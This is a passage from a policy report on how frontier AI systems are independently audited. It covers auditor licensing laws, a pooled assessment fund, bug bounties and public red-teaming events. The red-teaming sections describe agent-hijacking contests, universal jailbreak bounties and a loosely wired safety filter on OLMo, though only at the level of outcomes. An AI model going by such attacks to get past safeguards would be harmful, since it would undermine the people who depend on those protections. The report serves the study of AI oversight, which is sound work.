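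The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one with spare capacity. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the Under Secretary issued that licence as soon as the rules were due, the duty would begin around the middle of 2028.

Its passage is also doubtful. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hopes to pass it before the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), cites Politico's report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte.

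They are divided over state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning third-party audits. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists Illinois's audit law among the bill's targets. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing that would also leave room for stricter state rules.

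### Illinois, California and the European code

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

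Illinois requires an auditor to be qualified and independent, with no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. The developer hires the auditor. Accenture could probably audit Anthropic while selling services built on Claude if the state reads "financial interest" as only shareholdings and similar stakes, but it could not if the phrase includes a shared line of business.

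The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, as the annual compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act would. That is a narrower question than whether the company is safe, but more people can answer it.

California, by contrast, sets standards for auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Individuals, companies, universities and non-profits can qualify. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest and whether it is free from control by the company it assesses. An IVO may take payment from that company at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

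The governor signed the law on 9 September. It takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but designated IVOs may not appear until well after that. Companies will have a modest reason to use one, because an audit done to the state's standards is relevant evidence if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, though it doesn't decide the case.

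A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives it the same date as SB 813. A 2025 version would also have let the public report misconduct by auditors, and the state agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on it, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Companies can use a register to see which auditors meet the state's standards, but they still choose among them.

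The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also leaves the choice of evaluator to the company. Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose a systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if they fail to find a qualified evaluator. To use the second exception, a company must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty from the missing evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

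Some exception of this kind is reasonable because there are only a few hundred specialists in the world. Its weakness is that the company runs the search and sets the terms. If it offers four days of access and a small fee, good evaluators may decline, and the company can then report that it found none. The FRONTIER Act also allows for the shortage, but under that Act the duty begins only after the Under Secretary has licensed an IVO with spare capacity, so a public official decides whether a suitable auditor exists.

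### A fund that chooses and pays

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, would take the choice of auditor away from the company. They cite a steam boiler explosion that killed someone at a German brewery in 1865. A qualified technician could have found the fault. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV organisations that now inspect cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to set up something similar before their first disaster.

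Frontier companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and philanthropists could add to it. An independent non-profit would run the fund, taking advice from industry and civil society. It would decide which assessors were eligible, based on their record in red-teaming and their internal security, and would approve the methods they could use. When a company needed an assessment, the fund would select an assessor and pay it. After a set period, a different assessor would take over the work. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

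The proposal is a response to cases like Enron. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company's accounts while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie argue that Andersen ignored wrongdoing because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. An assessor working for the fund would not have this incentive, because the company it assessed could not dismiss it or reward it with more work.

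Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The largest companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year in mid-2025, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare that to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Capital spending is an awkward base because a company that rents its computing power may have little of it, and one that builds data centres for many purposes must decide how much to attribute to AI.

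A levy on revenue would be simpler. Reuters reported in August 2026, from an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annual run rate had passed $65 billion. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and this one is a reported figure that nobody has audited. A levy of 0.1% on $65 billion would yield

0.001 × $65 billion = $65 million a year.

That contribution from one company would pay for more than 100 of the most basic audits at $600,000 each, the top of the range that Brundage and colleagues give. If an assessor costs $400,000 a year including overheads and computing, it would pay for about 160 full-time assessors, which could be a large part of the existing workforce. A fund on this scale would run out of available assessors long before it had spent its money, so it would do better to spend part of the levy on training for the first few years.

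As proposed, the fund depends on the companies' goodwill. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. A company that disliked its assessments could stop contributing, and if only five companies paid equal shares, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. A compulsory levy would prevent this. The FRONTIER Act offers a small precedent, since it would have the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could pay for audits the same way.

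Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that long partnerships are efficient. Rotation is also more disruptive in AI than in accounting, because only a handful of organisations can do the work and an assessor that has spent a year learning a company's internal tools is hard to replace. The fund could preserve some of that knowledge by rotating the lead assessor and keeping some of the specialists.

### Which audits the state should do itself

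The fund would still send private assessors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines when a government should use its own staff. It compares who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft certification, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities monitoring, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the European Union's auditing of large online platforms.

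Public bodies did more of the work themselves when outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were poorly understood, checking a company's claims was expensive, and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues call this combination criticality. Public bodies were also more involved in concentrated markets, where there were few companies to inspect. In aviation, they were heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the security evidence, and public bodies judged only the auditors.

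From this they derive a rule for assigning each part of an audit according to how critical it is. A public body, or an auditor it appoints, should do the highly critical parts. Less critical parts should go to whoever has, or can most easily build, the staff, skills and access.

For AI, Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model testing, especially "white-box" tests, which give the tester access to a model's internal workings, and "grey-box" tests, which give partial access. Private firms under public oversight could handle most audits of governance and security, along with "black-box" tests, which use only a model's answers. Under this division, work like Apollo's with unreleased checkpoints and training data at OpenAI should go to a public body or an auditor it appoints, while Accenture could still review how a company makes decisions.

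The rule is sensible, but the nine cases don't prove that it works, because Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the regimes caught problems. They assumed that a regime works well when the auditor's characteristics fit the industry's conditions, so a country that had delegated too much in some industry would look like another example of normal practice. Aviation shows how a public body can be responsible for every step and still leave most of the checking to the company. It is one of the most public of the nine regimes, yet regulators left Boeing's own employees to certify nearly all of the 737 MAX.

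Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction like the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, as it does for nuclear safety and the life sciences. They call their staffing estimates rough first approximations.

### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest thing to such an inspectorate. Its staff are civil servants recruited through public advertisements. Ordinary civil service salaries would not attract many machine-learning researchers, so the institute adds an allowance for technical skills. Its advertisements for research posts in 2024 and 2025 offered total pay of roughly £65,000 to £145,000 depending on seniority, with the allowance making up around half. Applicants had several interviews, usually a technical exercise, and then security vetting. AI companies pay far more, but the institute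 has still hired senior people from them, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

A government can employ auditors without having the power to send them into a company. Britain has no law requiring frontier developers to admit the institute, so it relies on voluntary agreements, much as METR does. Developers don't pay the institute's staff, but they can still decide what the staff see.

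The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It finds it harder to compete on pay, because ordinary federal pay scales stop a little below $200,000 a year and American AI salaries are the highest in the world. Its legal position is also less settled. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have established CAISI in law and had it certify IVOs. The bill they introduced in July gave the licensing power to the new Under Secretary instead.

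House Republicans' proposals from the summer would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti, probably a little more than the British institute's £66 million. At $400,000 a person, that would pay for 250 staff, which is within the range Stein and colleagues have in mind, though CAISI might not be able to hire that many at federal salaries.

Another bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create an evaluation programme inside the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before developers can sell them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Participation would be compulsory for any developer above a set level of computing power. The department already runs nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has secure facilities and scientists with security clearance. These would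 help with tests too dangerous to hand to a contractor. This is the only one of these American proposals in which a public body would choose, pay and employ the testers.

### Slow hiring, politics and a licensed cartel

Public auditors may struggle to keep up, because governments hire slowly and AI companies release new models every few months. The British institute is a partial counterexample, since it outgrew METR and Apollo within a few years. Stein and colleagues add that public bodies gain expertise by doing audits, and that private auditors can help when there are too many audits for the state to handle. Licensing doesn't avoid the problem, because an official deciding whether an IVO's biology tests are adequate needs staff who understand them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would need such staff within 180 days.

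Political pressure is harder to deal with. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who grants and revokes licences, and Lau and colleagues describe why some people distrust that department. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large customer of chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the episode may have been innocent. But a well-connected AI company could ask a licensing official to be lenient with its IVO or to scrutinize a competitor's more closely.

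The FRONTIER Act contains some protection against officials ignoring or suppressing bad findings. Expert panels would advise on licences. State attorneys general could choose to receive the IVOs' reports and could sue developers, so a case could continue even if federal officials stopped pursuing it. The companies would also have to publish the reports in redacted form. A minister would find it harder to suppress a bad finding under these rules than in a system where the minister's own department held the only copy. This is an advantage of publicly supervised private auditors over a purely public inspectorate.

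Capture is a slower danger, in which a regulator comes to see things as the industry does. It can begin when the rules are written. California's agency must convene working groups on its auditing standards, and SB 813 requires them to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The agency would struggle to write good standards without these people, and competitors may expose each other's self-serving arguments. But competition won't help where all the companies want the same thing, such as short audits. The US House of Representatives bill would at least give legislators a warning by having the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry.

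Licensing could also create a cartel. If the government approves only three or four IVOs, they can charge high prices and keep newcomers out, and officials may hesitate to revoke a licence because a developer would then have nobody to assess it. Financial auditing has had this problem since Andersen collapsed after Enron, leaving four firms to audit nearly all the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act would let small specialists work as subcontractors to an IVO, and the yearly report to Congress would cover barriers to entry. California's openness to universities and non-profits might help more.

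As long as companies choose their own IVOs, licensing more of them makes it easier to find a lenient one, since a developer has little chance of finding one among three but probably can among 20. A government that wants a competitive market therefore has a strong reason to take the choice away from companies, either by drawing a qualified IVO at random or by letting a fund decide. Fathom's model and Koivula and Tlaie's work well together in this respect. A later section examines how random assignment has worked in another industry.

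Someone also has to check the auditors' work, whoever chooses them. In the United States, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee financial auditors. The board inspects a selection of each audit firm's past audits and gets most of its money from a fee on listed companies. Stein and colleagues would give part of this role to government AI institutes, which would review audits by others and identify best practices.

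An AI version couldn't copy the accountants' method exactly, because there would be so few audits. If five developers each received two IVO reports a year, checking one report in ten would mean one inspection a year, and a careless IVO could go years without one. It would be better for inspectors to repeat a few tests and interviews from every report, chosen after the IVO had finished so that it couldn't predict which parts would be checked. The inspectors would need the same access to the developer as the IVO had, so the law creating the inspection body would have to grant it.

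## Paid contractors, bounty hunters and volunteers

Contracts and licences both leave testing to small teams of chosen specialists. A company or public body could instead open some of the work to everyone, or to anyone who passes a light check.

The best reason to recruit openly is that many people with varied knowledge find failures that a small team misses. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that developers can't find every critical flaw themselves, especially when people use a system in ways its makers never considered. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose that a security researcher would miss. Open recruits also have less reason to please the company. METR admitted that its need for developers' goodwill affected how it wrote up the Hugging Face attack. Someone who enters a weekend competition and then returns to an unrelated job doesn't need that goodwill.

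### Two public exercises

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a red-teaming competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. The targets were AI agents, which act through tools such as databases and email. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants attacked agents running on 22 frontier models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a clerk with access to medical records. The organisers specified the forbidden behaviour in each job, and participants tried to cause it. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every target behaviour, and more capable models weren't reliably harder to break.

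The prize pool was $171,800, or about $2.80 for each successful attack. The whole pool was less than the $300,000 that Brundage and colleagues give as the low end for the most basic audit. This comparison makes the competition look like better value than it was, because the prizes exclude the cost of the platform, the models and the staff, and a successful attack is much less than an audit. Still, no small team could have made 1.8 million attempts by hand in a month. The organisers also turned 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark and ran it on models that had not been in the competition.

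Automated systems first judged whether an attack counted, and participants could appeal to human experts at the UK institute. Developers didn't judge attacks on their own models. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, hosted public red-teaming exercises in 2023 and 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the second exercise, in which 495 participants spent two days testing OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To win money, they had to show that the model fell short of its documentation, which the organisers had deliberately made over-ambitious. Participants filed 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a possible $10,000. One security engineer received $2,350 of that, and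 the average was about $15 per participant, so most of the others were close to being volunteers.

One participant with a background in policy research noticed that the documentation could be read as supporting the use of OLMo for legal advice. The participant showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the institute changed the documentation to rule this use out. Open recruitment is meant to produce findings like this, but the variety of participants depends on where organisers recruit. At this hacking conference, as one would expect, most participants concentrated on getting past the model's safeguards.

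### Four ways to recruit and pay

Expert contractors paid by the hour are usually professionals with a skill the testing team lacks, such as chemistry or law, and many do the work alongside another job. OpenAI vets and selects a network of outside testers, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The company commissions each piece of work, and some testers contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

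An hourly rate pays testers whether or not they find anything. This suits dull but necessary work, such as running the same test in 30 languages, but it doesn't reward testers for finding more in each hour. It also creates a small-scale version of the auditee-pays problem, since contractors who want more hours have a reason to please the company, which can give the next job to someone else.

Piece-rate crowdworkers sign up through online labour platforms and earn a fixed sum for each answer they rate or attack they write. Almost anyone with a computer can join, so an organiser can collect thousands of judgements quickly. Because the pay rewards volume, a worker who spends 20 minutes checking a doubtful answer earns less per hour than one who guesses. A later section covers whether paying people differently improves their work.

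Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that crowdworkers can judge whether an answer is coherent, but that most can't tell whether an answer about Iranian nuclear negotiations treats the competing arguments fairly. Forum AI sells evaluation by well-known experts, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is convincing for hard questions, but crowdworkers could still answer plenty of easier ones.

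Bounties and prizes attract security researchers, skilled hobbyists and others who are confident of finding something. They bear the risk of failure themselves. If *n* people each work *h* hours for a single prize *P*, their average pay is at most *P*/(*nh*). With a prize of $25,000 and 100 people who each work 40 hours, that is

$25,000 / (100 × 40) = $6.25 an hour,

which is below the American federal minimum wage, and if nobody succeeds they earn nothing. A careful search that finds no fault also earns nothing, although an auditor would very much like to know about it.

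Volunteers include academics, students and users who find a fault by chance. They may gain a publication, a reputation or the satisfaction of breaking a system. Nobody pays them to write a clear report or to check later whether the company's fix worked. In 2024 OpenAI offered legal protection to people who followed its rules when researching its models' behaviour, but it generally didn't pay them.

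Even reporting a flaw can be a lot of work. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that their forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. If a flaw affects several companies' models, the person who found it has to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues have built an open-source form, FLARE-AI, that can send one report to several developers and incident databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it.

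### What developers pay for

The developers' largest safety bounties are for universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably make a model break its rules on any question. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions with a single prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but used only five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize to $50,000 and made the programme permanent.

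Anthropic's top reward also rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. By March 2026 it was $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Rewards may have risen because universal jailbreaks are harder to find, or because the companies care more about finding them. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many people tried and how many succeeded.

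These biological programmes are only partly open, because hunters have to apply, describe their experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The companies also control the judging. Anthropic decides whether an answer is harmful enough to count, using its own criteria and at its "sole" discretion, whereas a government institute heard the appeals in the Gray Swan competition.

OpenAI (2026) opened a broader public safety bounty in March. It covers cases where a stranger hijacks a user's AI agent or an agent causes other material harm, but excludes ordinary jailbreaks. A few days after the launch, DIGIT reported two rewarded findings, with an average payment of $500. The Effective Altruism Forum post later counted six, and the recent average had fallen to the $250 minimum. The post suggests that the most likely explanation is that the systems were already fairly robust, but that few people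 may have known about the programme or OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay.

A hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify. The rule keeps out flukes, which saves the judges a great deal of time. But it also excludes some serious flaws, as the post's writer complains. Suppose an attack works on one agent in ten and the attacker tries it on 20 people's agents. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

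1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

A better rule would lower the threshold as the possible harm increased.

OpenAI pays much more for conventional security flaws. In November 2026 it raised the base bounty for a critical flaw in a core product to as much as $30,000, and an exceptional flaw can earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The $172,000 figure is more than three times the prize for a universal biological jailbreak, although Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that it is an illustration and nobody has yet received it. A hunter who can do both kinds of work has a financial reason to choose security.

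The bonuses include a five-tier loyalty programme that pays more at higher tiers. A hunter who has reached a high tier has more reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, so bounty hunters aren't always as independent of the company as advocates of open recruitment assume.

### Striking failures and systematic coverage

Critics object that bounties reward striking failures over systematic coverage. A bounty hunter can easily show a judge one alarming answer, but it takes much longer to establish how often a model gives such answers and on which subjects.

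At DEF CON, the judges at first rejected reports that showed only one bad answer from the model, because any such model will sometimes fail and one example doesn't reveal a pattern. This frustrated participants, so the judges introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single example and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. People then began to mass-produce single examples of jailbreaks, and the judges stopped paying $50 for these at the end of the first day.

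The security engineer who won the most money had relied on them, and the change annoyed him. After several discussions with the judges, he produced systematic demonstrations and won several of the larger rewards. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small early payments. They recommend paying mainly for systematic failures and giving limited recognition to single examples.

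Organisers can therefore pay for coverage if they define a finding carefully. Gray Swan introduced new behaviours and agents each week and awarded some prizes for the first break and others for quantity, which gave participants reasons to move on to new targets. Both exercises also recorded attempts. At DEF CON, organisers logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not show only the failures. An ordinary bounty gives the public, at best, a list of faults, and a short list may mean that the system is safe or that people did not look very hard.

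Bounties save a company the work of searching, but judging the reports still takes a lot of skilled time. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of the 200 reports to a small peer review, and they had help from legal and other specialists. They could also talk to participants face to face, which an online programme with thousands of entrants can't do. The problem is getting worse as AI makes plausible reports easy to write. In January 2026 the open-source software project curl ended its bounty after a flood of unreliable reports, some of them AI-generated, according to Clubic.

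### What outsiders can't see

Most reviewers recruited through open calls can test only a model's answers. They can't read its training records or find out whether staff followed the release rules, so they can't do large parts of an audit.

The DEF CON exercise shows that even without that access, they can show insiders where to look, as long as the insiders are willing to follow up on their reports. OLMo ran with a separate filter that was supposed to block harmful requests. Participants couldn't see how the filter was connected, but their reports led the judges to discover that their own team had connected it more loosely than the judges expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to answer again with an instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal.

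Companies can also give outsiders somewhat better access without opening their internal systems. The Gray Swan competition included several unreleased models. Anthropic gives its bounty hunters free use of a model with the same safeguards as its most advanced public one. Such access would be enough for many of the black-box tests that Stein and colleagues would leave to private testers. Checking an internal safety claim would still require embedded evaluators or inspectors.

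### Legal protection for researchers

A person who tests a model without the company's permission may lose their account or face a lawsuit. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. An academic whose work depends on access to a model might reasonably decide to study something else.

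In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, against people doing security research in good faith. But Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for instance, isn't looking for a security hole. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

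*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest that follows established practices for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to close researchers' accounts for doing that research. The proposal's most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their terms at the time, because it could then withdraw the protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked.

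The blog Freedom to Tinker reported that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for such protections. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that conventional security testing has rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that for AI flaws he just wrote a paper and put it online.

In January 2026 HackerOne published standard terms for good-faith AI research that companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts them agrees to treat such research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if a third party brings a claim against them over authorised work. The terms cover only systems that the company owns or controls.

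These terms include most of what the 2024 proposal asked for, but it is unclear whether frontier developers have accepted them. HackerOne's announcement listed Anthropic as a customer but named no AI developer that had adopted the terms. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Researchers therefore still depend largely on each company's own policy, which protects them less reliably than a statute would because the company can rewrite it.

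Researchers who don't trust a company's promise could report anonymously, but only three of the 12 systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey allow it. Those three include Anthropic's but neither of OpenAI's two channels.

### Confidentiality and disturbing material

Paid testers often have to agree to limits on what they disclose. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed, or to describe the safeguards they tested. A participant who thinks Anthropic has wrongly dismissed a serious finding therefore can't publish it for others to judge without permission.

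Anthropic has a good reason for some of this secrecy. Publishing a working method for extracting information about biological weapons is dangerous, even after one model has been fixed. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. But if biological jailbreaks transfer in the same way, the secrecy also stops bounty hunters from warning other developers without Anthropic's consent.

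Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish ordinary security flaws and asks only to coordinate the timing. Jailbreak hunters could have a narrower right. They could report privately to every affected developer and publish the number and severity of their findings, but not the methods. Companies could also publish how many reports they had received and rejected without endangering anyone.

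Testing can also harm the people who do it. Those who probe a model for violent or sexual material see that material whenever they succeed. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American content moderators who said viewing such material at work had damaged their mental health. Employers can reduce the harm by letting testers refuse certain subjects, limiting their hours and paying for counselling. Hourly contractors can take paid breaks, but piece-rate workers lose money whenever they stop. Bounty hunters and volunteers usually work alone, so others may not notice when they need help.

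Sexual images of children also put testers in legal danger, because possessing them is a crime in many countries whatever the purpose. A volunteer who found such an image and attached it to a report as evidence could be committing an offence. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on handling such material.

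## Reviewers drawn by lot or obliged to serve

Embedded evaluators, licensed verifiers, contractors and bounty hunters all choose to do the work, and the company under review usually has some influence over which of them does it. A lottery would remove that influence, and reviewers could no longer decline if the law required them to serve.

Drawing auditors by lot makes it hard for a company to choose a lenient one. Suppose a government has licensed 20 auditors and one of them passes everybody. A company that picks its own auditor can find out which one that is and hire it every year. Under a draw, the company has a 1 in 20 chance of getting that auditor each time. The company also can't befriend its reviewers in advance, because it doesn't know who they will be.

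Compulsory service would bring in capable people who would never volunteer. Some people who volunteer to audit AI companies already worry about AI and others want a job at one of the companies, so anyone who dislikes a report can attack the motives behind it, as David Sacks and others have done with METR. That attack would be harder to make on a university security researcher chosen at random. Compulsion could also spread work that now falls on a few hundred specialists.

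These arguments have been used for, or could support, three different designs: a random draw among accredited audit organisations, panels of ordinary citizens, and compulsory service for individual experts.

### A draw among accredited auditors

Many researchers want someone other than the developer to pick the auditor. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reviewed research on audits in other fields and saw significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to a group of auditors not chosen by the developer. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of company-chosen verifiers, so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment.

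Nobody seems to have proposed in detail choosing AI auditors by lottery, and it would be unusual in other industries too. Raji and colleagues compare 13 American audit schemes, including ones for nursing homes and organic food, and in all of them either the audited party or the regulator selects the auditor. One scheme does use chance, but only to decide which telecommunications equipment already on sale to audit.

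Adding a draw to a licensing law would be fairly simple. One licensed organisation would be drawn to do the whole audit and take responsibility for its conclusions. An assignment could last a year, long enough for two of the six-monthly reports that the FRONTIER Act would require. The audited company would pay a fixed amount into a pooled fund, which would pay the auditor. Each licensed organisation would train its own staff, and the licensing body would check that it had done so.

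The licence could also require an auditor to accept any assignment it has the staff for. The cab-rank rule similarly obliges English barristers to take cases in their field even if they dislike the client. The requirement would stop auditors from turning down the riskiest systems. Auditors would need some protection from lawsuits, or they might not apply for a licence.

Drawing auditors by lot achieves little when there are only a few to choose from. Connecticut's AI law, enacted in spring 2026, sets up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, according to AI Frontiers. Suppose two of the five are excluded because they do business with the developer, and a rotation rule excludes a third because it did the last audit. The draw is then between two organisations, and the developer can prepare for both.

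A company could deliberately shrink the pool of eligible auditors by offering the strictest ones consulting work, which would disqualify them for a conflict of interest. To prevent this, the licensing body could forbid such work as a condition of the licence. An auditor that accepted it would then lose the chance to audit any developer, so the offer would be much less attractive.

Drawing new reviewers often would also waste what the previous ones had learned, as rotation would under a pooled fund. But Raji and colleagues cite evidence from several industries that auditors go easier on companies they know well. Assignments of two or three years would probably be a better compromise than one-year assignments.

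### Panels of ordinary citizens

Most published proposals for lotteries in AI governance would select members of the general public. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) called for a global assembly of randomly selected people to agree on limits for AI, and for local assemblies to write specific policies. They noted that the OECD had counted close to 600 deliberations based on random selection in 20 years, and gave the Irish assemblies on marriage equality and abortion as famous examples.

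Connected by Data published five templates for citizens' assemblies on AI, including one for reviewing AI summits and scientific reports. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council in response to the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that people chosen by lot should shape how companies develop and deploy AI, but it says on its web page on the subject that it has no active project.

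Nearly all of this work is about what the rules should be. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* comes closer to auditing because it describes several citizen juries working in parallel on advanced AI, including one on safety review.

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sensibly argues that citizens on such a jury are well placed to say what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They lack the speed and specialist knowledge needed to diagnose a technical incident, and the details may be dangerous to share with them. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set beforehand.

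A panel would be well suited to the moral part of the FRONTIER Act's test, which is how much catastrophic risk a model's benefits would justify. It could set that threshold once a year, and auditors could apply it to each new model. A panel could also read a finished audit and decide whether the company had responded reasonably.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes a hypothetical British assembly on the risks of AI persuasion. Organisers would choose 100 people by lot to match the population in geography, age, gender, education and home ownership. The members would meet for six full days and four evenings, 60 hours in all, and learn from written materials and testimony from experts and interested groups. A citizens' jury is smaller and quicker. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) describes juries of 12 to 24 people that meet for two to seven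 days and work best with one clearly defined question. A group this small can't represent the full range of public opinion, and it may fall into groupthink.

Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, describes France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, in which 150 people chosen by lot met for seven sessions over several months. They received payment and, where relevant, compensation for lost earnings. Legal and technical experts helped them, but participants sometimes felt that the experts were steering the discussion. Activists also lobbied participants near the venue.

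The choice of who teaches the reviewers would matter even more for AI, because so many experts work for the developers or hope to. A company that could no longer choose its reviewers might regain influence by supplying the people who brief them. A panel should therefore hear from experts who disagree with each other, and choose some of them itself.

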